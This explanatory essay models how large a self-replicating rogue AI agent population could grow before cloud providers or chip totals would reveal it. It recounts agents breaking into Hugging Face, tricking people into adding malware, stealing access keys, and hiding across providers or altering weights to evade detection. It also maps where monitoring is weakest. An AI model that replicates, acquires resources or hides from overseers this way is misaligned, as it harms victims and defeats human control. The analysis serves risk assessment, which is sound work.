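# How large a rogue AI agent population could grow before it stood out from normal computing use

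## What a rogue agent population is and how its growth is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it on a computer, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. Ordinarily a person or a company starts the agent, pays for the computer and switches the agent off when the work ends. A rogue agent population is a set of AI agents that run without human permission and can add more agents to the set. These agents would have to find their own money or computers to keep running. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) gives a mathematical model of this kind of growth and presents it as a prediction, because nobody had yet observed a takeoff.

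The world already runs a vast amount of ordinary computing, and a good deal of it consists of legitimate AI agents. One more agent would not stand out among them, though a hundred million probably would. It is unclear at what size between those two somebody would notice a rogue population, and how long the population would take to reach that size.

Agents have already misbehaved in large numbers without forming such a population. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days of the break-in, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. About 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast.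 Crawley and Tanaka cite the episode as an example of agents recruiting other running agents, which is one way for a population to grow. But OpenAI had started these agents and supplied their computing, so they depended on the company to keep running. The same goes for the models that tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source project while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing them, an incident described in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

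A botnet, a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, is more similar to a rogue agent population. Botnets can be very large, they run without the permission of the machines' owners, and some spread by themselves. Unlike a rogue agent population, though, a botnet has a human operator who picks the targets, collects the proceeds and can order it to stop. Air, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, make the same distinction within AI, between "AI worms" that people deploy on purpose and agents that replicate on their own initiative. If the person who released a worm loses control of it or abandons it, its agents become a rogue agent population, and there is "no single off switch".

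### Where the idea comes from

The idea took its present form in 2023, when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By their definition a system has this capability to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

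- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it has got hold of, into more computing power;
- install its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The METR researchers deliberately left escaping from a developer's control off the list. Someone might leak or steal a model's weights, in which case the system would have nothing to escape from, and the researchers wanted a threshold that still bounded the risk in that case. They cared about replication because once a system can multiply outside human control, anyone assessing the danger has to consider what "thousands or millions of copies" could do with years of running time, including spending their money on more copies.

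In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents on GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, all of which the researchers judged easier than replicating in the wild. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to installing a small open model on a rented server and carrying out a phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers called them "far from capable" of autonomous replication but would not say the same of the next generation of models.

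Developers and governments took up the concept. Air and colleagues note that past versions of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability to track and guard against, and that the UK's AI Security Institute tests for it. In Air and colleagues' own experiments in 2026, agents hacked into other machines and copied themselves there. But Crawley and Tanaka point out that an agent can add another without starting a lasting population. Additions have to outpace losses, and agents drop out when their money runs out, when they lose access to a machine or when someone shuts them down.

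### What counts as one instance

An instance is one running agent together with the model, software and hardware it needs. The size of a population is the number of its instances.

What a new instance consists of depends on how it was created. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication strictly, requiring the agent to set up a complete working replica, with model weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines. Crawley and Tanaka use a broader definition, in which agents could copy out their own weights, break into someone's computers and download an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download), steal a paying customer's access keys and run more agents on the developer's own servers, or win over an agent that is already running. The broader definition is more useful for asking when a population would be noticed, because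 an agent on a stolen key belongs to the population as much as one on a hacked server does, and may be harder to spot.

Their counting rules are strict in another respect. They count active AI systems and ignore machines, processes and individual requests to a model. Copying weights to a new disk adds nothing until a new agent is running there and can help to add others. A controlling agent with a staff of subagents counts once if they act as a single system. (This leaves room for argument, because it is not always obvious whether forty agents sharing a plan are one system or forty.)

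The hardware needed to run an instance varies widely, mainly because models need different amounts of memory. A model's weights have to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. At one byte per weight, a common setting, a model with 70 billion weights fills 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and its updated version, the H200, has 141, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The 70-billion-weight model therefore fits on a single H100, with a little room left for the text in progress. A model with 120 billion weights needs two H100s or one H200.

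Larger models need a whole server or more. GLM-5, an open-weight model with 744 billion weights, would fill ten H100s at one byte per weight, though SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe it running on one server of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The leading developers of closed models do not publish their models' sizes. If one were five terabytes, its weights alone would fill 63 H100s. Air and colleagues warn that a rogue agent using the most capable models would first have to steal or recreate the weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure to run them.

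### Agents and chips are different counts

One loaded copy of a model can serve many agents at once, so counting chips does not give the size of the population. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models this with a "batch size", the number of users whose text a system processes at the same time. Providers have good reason to keep batches large. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that the arithmetic inside a language model is a long series of matrix multiplications, which chips do most efficiently when many requests go through together. However, each user tends to get answers more slowly as the batch grows. imec's *How many devs*, a Belgian research centre's guide for companies thinking of buying their own AI chips, gives the example of one set of hardware serving forty-eight agent sessions in parallel.

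The hardware a population needs is therefore

chips = (instances ÷ agents per copy) × chips per copy.

A population of 1,000 agents running a model that needs eight H100s would occupy 8,000 chips if each agent had its own copy of the model. If 48 agents shared each copy, 21 copies would be enough, and the population would fit on 168 chips, a reduction by a factor of nearly fifty. A population that starts with one agent on one server might therefore double five times before it needs a second server. Sharing also makes the population more vulnerable, because anyone who switches off that server removes all its agents at once.

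To compare different kinds of chip, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

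H100e is a good measure of arithmetic speed but a rough measure of how many agents a chip can run, because it leaves out memory. The main difference between an H200 and an H100 is that the H200 can hold a much larger model, which its H100e rating barely reflects. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so an average H100e could support about 1.8 times as many agents at the end of that year as at the beginning. The choice of model matters even more. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the same two years of chip production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The number of agents in a rogue population that uses 1,000 H100e therefore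 depends on which model it runs and how many agents share a copy.

### Doublings and elapsed time

A population whose members each add new members at a steady rate grows by a constant factor in equal stretches of time, and the easiest factor to work with is two. The number of doublings between two sizes is

n = log₂(target size ÷ starting size),

and the time they take is

elapsed time = n × doubling time.

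A population that starts with one instance grows to 1,024 after ten doublings. This takes ten days if it doubles every day, or ten months if it doubles every month. Another ten doublings bring it to about a million.

In these formulas, an error in the target size matters much less than an error in the doubling time. If the target is twice as large as assumed, the population needs one more doubling, and if it is a hundred times as large, fewer than seven more. But if each doubling takes twice as long as assumed, the population takes twice as long to reach the target. Uncertainty about shared hardware also has a limited effect, since assuming forty-eight agents per copy instead of one changes the number of doublings by only 5.6.

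The formulas can also be used to calculate the doubling time from a population's growth over a known period. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and reach about 100,000 instances by November. Starting from a single instance, that is 16.6 doublings in four or five months, which implies a doubling time of little more than a week.

The doubling time in question is the time in which the population doubles after losses are subtracted, and losses can stretch it a great deal. In the simplest version of Crawley and Tanaka's model every instance keeps trying to add others. An attempt lasts a time τ and succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ new instances on average, and over the same interval the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The size N then changes as

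τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ),

which gives exponential growth with a doubling time of τ ln 2 ÷ (κq − μ). Suppose an attempt takes a week, half of all attempts succeed, and each success adds one instance. Without losses the population doubles in about ten days. If it loses 30% of its instances a week (the loss rate), doubling takes three and a half weeks, and at 40% nearly seven. At 50% growth stops altogether. These inputs are invented, and Crawley and Tanaka offer their equations as a toy model with no claim to numerical accuracy, but the pattern does not depend on the particular numbers. When additions and losses nearly cancel, a small change in either has a large effect on the doubling time.

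### When the clock starts and what stops it

Growth is measured from onset, the moment the population first begins to sustain itself. Onset can come well after the first act of misbehaviour. An agent might escape its developer, run for weeks on one stolen account and only then start adding accounts faster than it loses them. The population may also have more than one instance at onset. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI has run some 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem. A group of that size that went rogue together would skip the first thirteen doublings from a single instance.

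Background use is all the ordinary computing that the population has to stand out from. The visibility threshold is the population size at which a given measure would show something unusual, so each measure has its own threshold. A population would have to be very large to show up as a share of the world's AI computing capacity, and somewhat smaller to noticeably affect a cloud provider's revenue, but a single instance might set off an alarm on one customer's account. Some thresholds also change over time. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the world's computing capacity doubles roughly every nine months, so a population that doubled no faster than that would never take up a larger share of it.

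A rogue agent population can pass a threshold without anyone understanding what it is. An instance is detected when someone notices one misbehaving account, machine or agent and stops it. The growth equation counts this as a loss. The security team closes the account, perhaps files it as ordinary fraud, and the remaining instances carry on. The population is recognized only when someone understands that many separate instances belong to one growing whole. Detection can come long before recognition. A comment on *OpenAI trained its models for months while those models were…* points out that the first agent to use OpenAI's message board only left a useful note, which was hard to fault by itself, and that the coordination was visible only in the pattern of activity across the company's infrastructure. In that case one company held all the records, but a rogue agent population might be spread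 over dozens of providers, each of which sees only its own part.

An investigator could also notice the population long before any aggregate figure changed, if they happened to find the same software and payment trail behind two closed accounts. So the number of doublings alone does not determine whether recognition would come days, months or years after onset.

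## How many doublings lead from one copy to a visible share of computing

The broadest measure of a rogue agent population is its share of the world's AI chips, so counting the doublings requires first estimating how many chips exist.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the total from chipmakers' revenue, company disclosures and industry analysts' work. Using those estimates, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Fewer were running, because a chip takes weeks or months after sale to start operating in a data centre. About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. The stock had roughly tripled during the year.

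The stock has grown a good deal since then. In October 2026, Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That rate describes additions to the stock. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of that was new. Additions 2.5 times as large in 2026 would be 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million at the end of December. This is 2.7-fold growth in a year, close to the 2.6-fold that Li reported in November. For early December 2026, 50 million is a reasonable round figure.

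A second estimate of the total can be derived from *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which reports Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large AI data centres as of July 2026. Their combined capacity is about 12 million H100e, roughly 27% of the AI computing deployed worldwide, which implies a total of about 44 million H100e. The growth rates above would give only about 36 million by the end of July. The count includes sites still under construction, which may explain some of the gap.

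The gap between 36 and 44 million is 0.3 of a doubling, so it hardly affects the count. The sales estimates have wider errors than that. For most chips and quarters, Epoch AI gives ranges that span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction from the middle. The estimates cover only the five largest chip designers and do not subtract retired chips. Even if the estimate of the whole stock were off by a factor of 1.5, the number of doublings would change by only 0.6.

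### From one chip to a share of the total

The table below applies the doubling formula from the previous section. Most columns use the end-of-2025 figure of 20 million H100e because it is based directly on sales data. The last column uses 50 million.

| Share of the stock | H100e, out of 20 million | Doublings from one instance on one chip | Doublings from one instance on eight chips | Doublings from 10,000 one-chip instances | Doublings from one instance on one chip, stock of 50 million |
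| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 11.0 | 8.0 | already past | 12.3 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 15.6 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| All of it | 20,000,000 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 11.0 | 25.6 |

If each instance needs eight chips instead of one, the population reaches any given share three doublings sooner. Starting with 10,000 instances instead of one saves 13.3 doublings, while tripling the world's stock of chips adds 1.6. The bottom row is only an upper limit, since a population could hardly keep doubling on schedule while it took over the last half of the world's chips.

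The table assumes each instance has its own hardware. If 48 agents shared each chip, every entry in the one-chip columns would rise by 5.6 doublings, and the population at 0.1% of 20 million H100e would be 960,000 agents.

Each row of the table up to 1% is ten times the one before, so a tenfold error in the threshold changes the count by only 3.3 doublings. Those doublings take a little over three weeks if the population doubles every week, and ten months if it doubles every three months.

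A 0.1% share of computing, or 20,000 H100e, would be very hard to see because the total grows so fast. That many chips would fill a substantial data centre, but the industry adds 33 million H100e a year, or about 90,000 a day, so it adds 20,000 in a little over five hours. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's own AI chips, the TPUs that Broadcom supplies, came to about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than 20,000 H100e a day, and double the previous quarter's shipments.

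Smuggled chips offer a comparison at a larger scale. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world stock at the time, or about 19 doublings from a single chip. The comparison is loose because smuggling moves hardware across a border, whereas a rogue agent population could use chips that never leave the rack. Smuggling is also known to happen, yet its size is still uncertain by a factor of more than five, which suggests that someone looking only at world totals could miss a population of several hundred thousand chips.

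### The same count in money

A cloud provider has no direct view of the world's chips, but it does know what its own customers pay. If the instances rent their chips, the number of doublings from one chip to a given share of a provider's revenue is

n = log₂(share × yearly revenue ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760)),

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The bottom half of the fraction is what it costs to rent one chip around the clock.

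This estimate assumes round figures of $2.50 per H100-hour and $100 billion a year in revenue for the provider. One chip then costs $21,900 a year, and 0.1% of the provider's revenue, $100 million, pays for about 4,600 chips. A population that started on one chip would reach that number in 12.2 doublings.

The price can be checked against what large customers pay. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its fleet grew from around 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e that year. If the fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100e, which gives a price of $2.00 per H100e-hour. Rental prices then rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, so $2.60 is a fair guess for a similar contract. Some customers pay much more. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e,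 and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Spread over Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 per H100e-hour, so the true price is lower. Raising the price from $2.00 to $5.70 changes the result by only 1.5 doublings.

Two customers together already spend nearly the $100 billion assumed here as one provider's revenue, though they divide it among several providers. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. At a provider with a tenth of the assumed revenue, a rogue population would reach the same percentage 3.3 doublings sooner. The next table extends the calculation to small firms, using $2.50 an hour throughout.

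| Provider's yearly revenue (assumed) | Chips that 0.1% of revenue would rent | Doublings to 0.1% | Doublings to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | 4,566 | 12.2 | 15.5 |
| $10 billion | 457 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| $1 billion | 46 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| $100 million | 5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

A population running on 1,000 chips, all rented from one provider, would pay about $22 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a provider with annual sales of $100 billion and 2.2% for one with $1 billion. For a provider with $100 million, it would be 22%, and staff would presumably be familiar with so large a customer.

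The effect is much the same when measured in chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world in August 2024 was a Google site at Papillion, with the equivalent of about 80,000 H100 chips. If a provider's whole fleet were that size, 0.1% of it would be 80 chips. A population would reach that number in 6.3 doublings, eight fewer than it needs to reach 0.1% of the world total.

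However, this early warning depends on the population being concentrated. If it spreads over all providers in proportion to their size, it has the same share everywhere, and a small provider would notice it no sooner than a large one. An uneven spread also helps it hide. Dividing the instances equally among 50 similar providers, instead of keeping them all at one, adds 5.6 doublings before any provider reaches its threshold.

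The formula also assumes that a new instance brings in new revenue, which may not be true when chips are scarce. Epoch AI describes the supply of computing in 2026 as tight, and its study of a possible compute crunch found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If every chip already has a willing buyer, an instance that rents one displaces another customer, and the provider earns about the same as it would have anyway. An instance on a hacked machine pays no rent. The number of doublings in the table is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

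Legitimate customers also move the totals by far more than the thresholds in question. Anthropic's computing bill reportedly went from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second, and it was nearly $10 billion in the third. The last of those increases, in a single quarter, was some 150 times the $25 million a quarter that corresponds to 0.1% of $100 billion a year. (Whether a provider can see past such swings depends on what its alarms compare, which is a separate matter from the totals.)

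### When the background grows as well

So far the stock of chips has stood still while the population doubled. In reality both grow, and the population's share of the total rises only as fast as it outgrows the rest. If the population doubles every T(population) months, its size after t months has gone up by a factor of 2 to the power t ÷ T(population). The background has gone up by 2 to the power t ÷ T. Dividing one by the other gives the growth of the share, which doubles in a time T(share) such that

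1/T(share) = 1/T(population) − 1/T.

With a background that doubles every seven months, a population that doubles every three months doubles its share only every 5.25 months.

The seven-month doubling time comes from January 2026, when Epoch AI fitted a trend to chip sales since 2022 and estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of six to eight months for the doubling time. The later estimate by You is nine months, mainly because it leaves out the surge of 2023, when additions grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

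The next table shows how this changes the time needed to grow from one chip to 0.1% of the world's stock. With a starting stock of 50 million H100e, that growth takes 15.6 doublings. The doubling times in the first column are only examples.

| Population doubles every | Share doubles every, 7-month background | Share doubles every, 9-month background | Time to 0.1%, fixed background | Time to 0.1%, 9-month background |
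| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 7.2 days | 7.2 days | 3.6 months | 3.7 months |
| 1 month | 1.2 months | 1.1 months | 16 months | 18 months |
| 3 months | 5.25 months | 4.5 months | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 6 months | 42 months | 18 months | 7.8 years | 23 years |
| 9 months | share shrinks | share stays level | 12 years | never |

Growth in the world's computing barely changes the wait for a population that doubles every week, but it lengthens the wait from eight years to 23 for one that doubles every six months. The 23-year figure assumes that the world's chips keep doubling every nine months, which they cannot do for that long, so it is not a forecast. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, with no guarantee of rapid growth afterwards. If the build-out slowed, a slow-growing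 population's share of computing would rise at closer to the population's own growth rate.

The choice of background is less obvious than it looks in the formula. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling every five and a half months. A population of agents that doubles every three months would double its share of that capacity every 6.7 months, compared with 4.5 months in the table. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, doubling every six months, and OpenAI's about threefold.

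Some backgrounds grow much faster still. The same collection includes a finding that use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If a rogue agent population inside a company like that doubled every three months, its share of agent activity would halve every month and a half. Legitimate use seems unlikely to grow at that pace for long, and the figure covers a single group of unusually heavy users. But a rogue population needs cover only until it is large enough to survive being noticed, and for a small one, some months of very fast legitimate growth might be enough.

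The formula applies only to thresholds set as a share of computing. If a provider reviews every new account that rents more than a hundred chips, growth in the rest of its business does not change that limit, so only the population's own doubling time matters.

### Who could see a rise

Public data do not contain any of these shares, so they would have to come from private records. Epoch AI's figures for the world stock count chips, and a rogue agent population that rents or breaks into existing machines does not change the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. An image of a data centre can show its cooling equipment and construction progress, but not whose software is running inside.

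Chip owners are better placed to notice such a population, and a few companies own most of the capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. If a population running on 20,000 chips had been spread in proportion to ownership, about 14,000 of those chips would have belonged to these five companies. By sharing information, the five could in principle have examined most of the population.

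The owner of AI chips often knows little about what they are doing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, even when an AI developer uses them full time, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Cloud companies can also be tenants. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller companies that specialise in AI chips, then rents it out to its own customers. Suppose OpenAI is the final customer in such a chain, and a rogue agent is using a key stolen from one of OpenAI's users. The chips' owner sees Microsoft as its tenant, and Microsoft sees OpenAI as its customer. Both would expect the chips to be busy, and only OpenAI has the user account whose activity has changed.

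For agents of this kind the developer's own fleet is the relevant background, and it is much smaller than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e in use (median estimate) | 90% confidence interval | Doublings from one chip to 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.8 |
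| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10.6 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 10.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 10.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 9.3 |

A population would thus reach 0.1% of one developer's computing three and a half to five doublings before it reached 0.1% of the world's 20 million chips. The true lead is a little larger, because developers also use their chips for research and training. OpenAI used only about half of its computing in 2025 to serve models, and a population that started on a single chip would reach 0.1% of that half after 9.8 doublings.

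A population running open-weight models would not use any of these developers' accounts. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but it likely includes open-weight models, smaller developers, and the systems that choose what people see on social media. It also includes people who rent chips by the hour to run downloaded models, and would include a rogue agent that did the same. The chip provider would know the customer's payment details and how many chips the account was using, but no model developer would be able to read the requests.

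Such an agent could also rent computing outside the five largest owners, since others hold about 29% of the capacity. Epoch AI places a significant minority of the world total under "Other", meaning customers outside the big cloud companies, the leading developers and China. About 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in China, against 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An American regulator that obtained the records of every American provider would still not see the Chinese share. That share is 10% of 50 million H100e, or 5 million, which is enough for a population that started on a single chip and doubled 22 times.

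## The case that growth would outrun notice

A rogue agent population could double a dozen times on rented chips before its spending reached 0.1% of a large provider's revenue, and it would take even longer to use 0.1% of the world's chips. Some people who worry about such populations conclude that by the time anyone understood what was happening, the agents would be too numerous or scattered to remove.

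In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) considers an agent that rents a chip for $1 an hour. If the agent can earn $1 an hour, continuously and without help, it can pay for its own computing, and the result is "something like an exponential process".

An agent that earns $1 an hour only breaks even, because it has nothing left after rent to put toward a second chip. But ten agents that each earn $1.10 an hour can pay for an eleventh, and each new agent adds a little more money for the next. The $1 rent is a round number, and $2.50 an hour is closer to the price of an H100 in 2026. At that price, an agent with a chip to itself would have to earn $2.50 an hour to break even, but 48 agents sharing the chip would need only about five cents an hour each.

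Segerie thought the number of agents would probably level off, but did not estimate at what size. The remaining population might be "like an endemic virus that is hard to shut down". The model's weights would already be on file-sharing networks, where nobody could delete them. Even if every cloud provider restarted every machine, people could launch the model again, or agents could lie dormant on local computers, and a single survivor could restart the spread. On this view, even a small population could survive discovery if it were in more places than anyone could clear at once.

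The argument depends on agents that can hide and adapt as well as earn enough to support themselves. Segerie gives the example of an agent that retrains itself slightly so that its weights no longer match the published file's digital fingerprint. Segerie put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60% if AI reached that level. The first versions would probably be much cruder, and people could stop them if they caused enough disruption. Segerie was most uncertain about whether such disruption would provide a convincing warning in time.

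METR's researchers also thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy clusters of rogue agents, according to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, PulseAugur's machine-written summary of a METR post. METR still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for this threat and concentrated on measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

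### Why most of the waiting happens at small sizes

A population that doubles at a steady rate spends most of its history far below any visibility threshold. Take 0.1% of the world's chips in December 2026, which is 50,000 H100e. A population that starts on one chip gets there in 15.6 doublings, but it is still below 5,000 chips for the first 12.3 of them, or 79% of the time. For 57% of the time it is below 500. In general, if the threshold is n doublings away, the share of the time that the population spends below a fraction f of the threshold is

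1 − log₂(1/f) ÷ n.

Half of the growth comes in the last doubling before the threshold, and seven-eighths in the last three. The population's total running time follows the same pattern, so if every instance had the same small chance of attracting attention each day, half of the expected discoveries would come in the last doubling.

Growth also continues while people work out what they have found. If they respond r days after the discovery and the population doubles every T days, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(r/T) by then. During a 30-day investigation, a population that doubles every eight days grows 13-fold, while one that doubles every 45 days grows by only 60%. A population that doubles several times during an investigation can therefore escape it, even if the investigation starts promptly.

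The mathematics is simple and correct, but it assumes steady doubling. If a population stalls at 40 instances, the last few doublings never happen. The calculation also considers only the total population, while a provider may close an account that looks suspicious, however few instances are behind it.

### Amodei's warning about swarms

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, considered a population that starts large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) took the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. The agents involved did little economic damage, but he argued that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. Because AI was improving so fast, he worried that between March and September 2027, six to twelve months after the essay appeared, such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", at a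 possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei gives no population size or doubling time, but the swarm he warns of would take less time to grow large than a single agent would. A population that started with about 1,200 agents, the number that shared OpenAI's message board, would skip the first ten doublings.

The second is that a botnet takes over machines without paying for them, and it can do this very quickly. The human-run botnet Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and peaked above 600,000 that November, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about Amodei's essay. If Mirai started from one device, it doubled every hour and a half on the first day, then only about three more times before its peak.

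However, Mirai is a poor guide to how fast agents could multiply. Such botnets consist largely of cameras, routers and similar devices, which have far too little memory to run a capable language model. Under Crawley and Tanaka's counting rules, a captured camera adds to the population only if a new agent runs on it. If a few hundred agents on rented servers controlled a million such devices, which might be possible, the population would still be a few hundred.

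A swarm that starts on its developer's computers also has to move to other computers, or the developer can switch it off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, described how that might happen in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An agent could contact a cloud provider and arrange to run on outside hardware. Nobody could then unplug it, he said, because it would be paying its own bills or because the people paying "just don't know that you're there". It could spread further by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

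Only the second way of paying hides the agent from the person billed, and only until that person checks the bill. Amodei's scenario does not need even this secrecy. People would certainly notice a takeover of the internet, but Amodei's concern is whether they could still reverse it. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that some experts doubt such a takeover is feasible.

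### Ånestrand's scenario in numbers

The most detailed numerical version of the case is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, published in May 2025 by Alvin Ånestrand, who writes a blog about AI forecasting. It is an alternative to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In Ånestrand's story, a developer builds the first model capable of replicating on its own in early 2026, and about six months later somebody releases the weights of a model capable enough to do the same. Some people run this model carelessly, and others set it loose on purpose, often with cryptocurrency to get started.

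The population reaches about 100,000 instances in November 2026, about 1 million by April 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. The table shows the doubling times, calculated by assuming a single copy at the start of July and dating the November and April figures to the middle of the month.

| Period | Growth | Doublings | Days | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to mid-November 2026 | 1 to 100,000 | 16.6 | 137 | 8 days |
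| Mid-November 2026 to mid-April 2027 | 100,000 to 1 million | 3.3 | 151 | 45 days |
| Mid-April to the end of June 2027 | 1 million to 1.7 million | 0.8 | 77 | 100 days |

The eight-day figure is almost certainly too short for Ånestrand's scenario, in which many people launch agents at about the same time. If 100 copies started in July, they would need only ten doublings to reach 100,000, one every 14 days. With 1,000 copies the doubling time would be 21 days, and with 10,000 it would be 41 days, nearly the same as in the following period. New launches during the autumn would lengthen it further, because the population would have had to produce fewer of the agents itself. The scenario therefore fits a fairly steady doubling time of about six weeks just as well as an explosive start followed by a sharp slowdown.

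These numbers assume that in November 2026, 70% of the agents are trying to earn money and another 20%, which started with government resources, are engaged in cyberwarfare. They also assume that defenders shut down many of the most harmful agents first, but cannot remove the rest without closing most of the world's data centres, which would cost too much. A supporting analysis, the "Rogue AI Count Forecast", estimates a saturation level at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult, and the population is still below that level in November. In a comment, Ånestrand estimated that the human-level model that takes over in 2027 could reach "a few million instances at most", because it is so large.

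Hardware could make that ceiling very low. In the scenario, a stolen model called Agent-2 replaces the early agents in 2027, and Ånestrand describes its size only as very large. If it took up five terabytes and every instance had its own copy, a million instances would need 63 million H100e, more than the world stock in December 2026. If 48 agents shared each copy, the million instances would need about 1.3 million H100e, still 2.6% of that stock. Switching to a larger model would also make the population's chip use grow faster than its number of instances, so it might show up in measures of computing capacity sooner than the doubling times in the table suggest.

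In the scenario, though, people notice long before that. Governments form teams to track rogue agents within the first few months, and news reports cause a brief public panic. The agents survive because the response is too slow and too narrow. In early 2027, new identity checks at cloud providers make it harder to rent chips, but many agents get around them by hacking, stealing identities or persuading people to help.

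One episode does depend on secrecy. A cloud provider sees several accounts buying large amounts of computing with cryptocurrency and running unusually memory-hungry workloads, and realises that a very capable AI may be behind them. It expects the authorities to confiscate the equipment without compensation if it reports this, so the provider or one of its employees instead copies the model's weights and sells access to them. A rogue AI could plausibly be detected in this way without the authorities finding out, although someone would have to accept a serious legal risk.

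### What silence in 2026 can show

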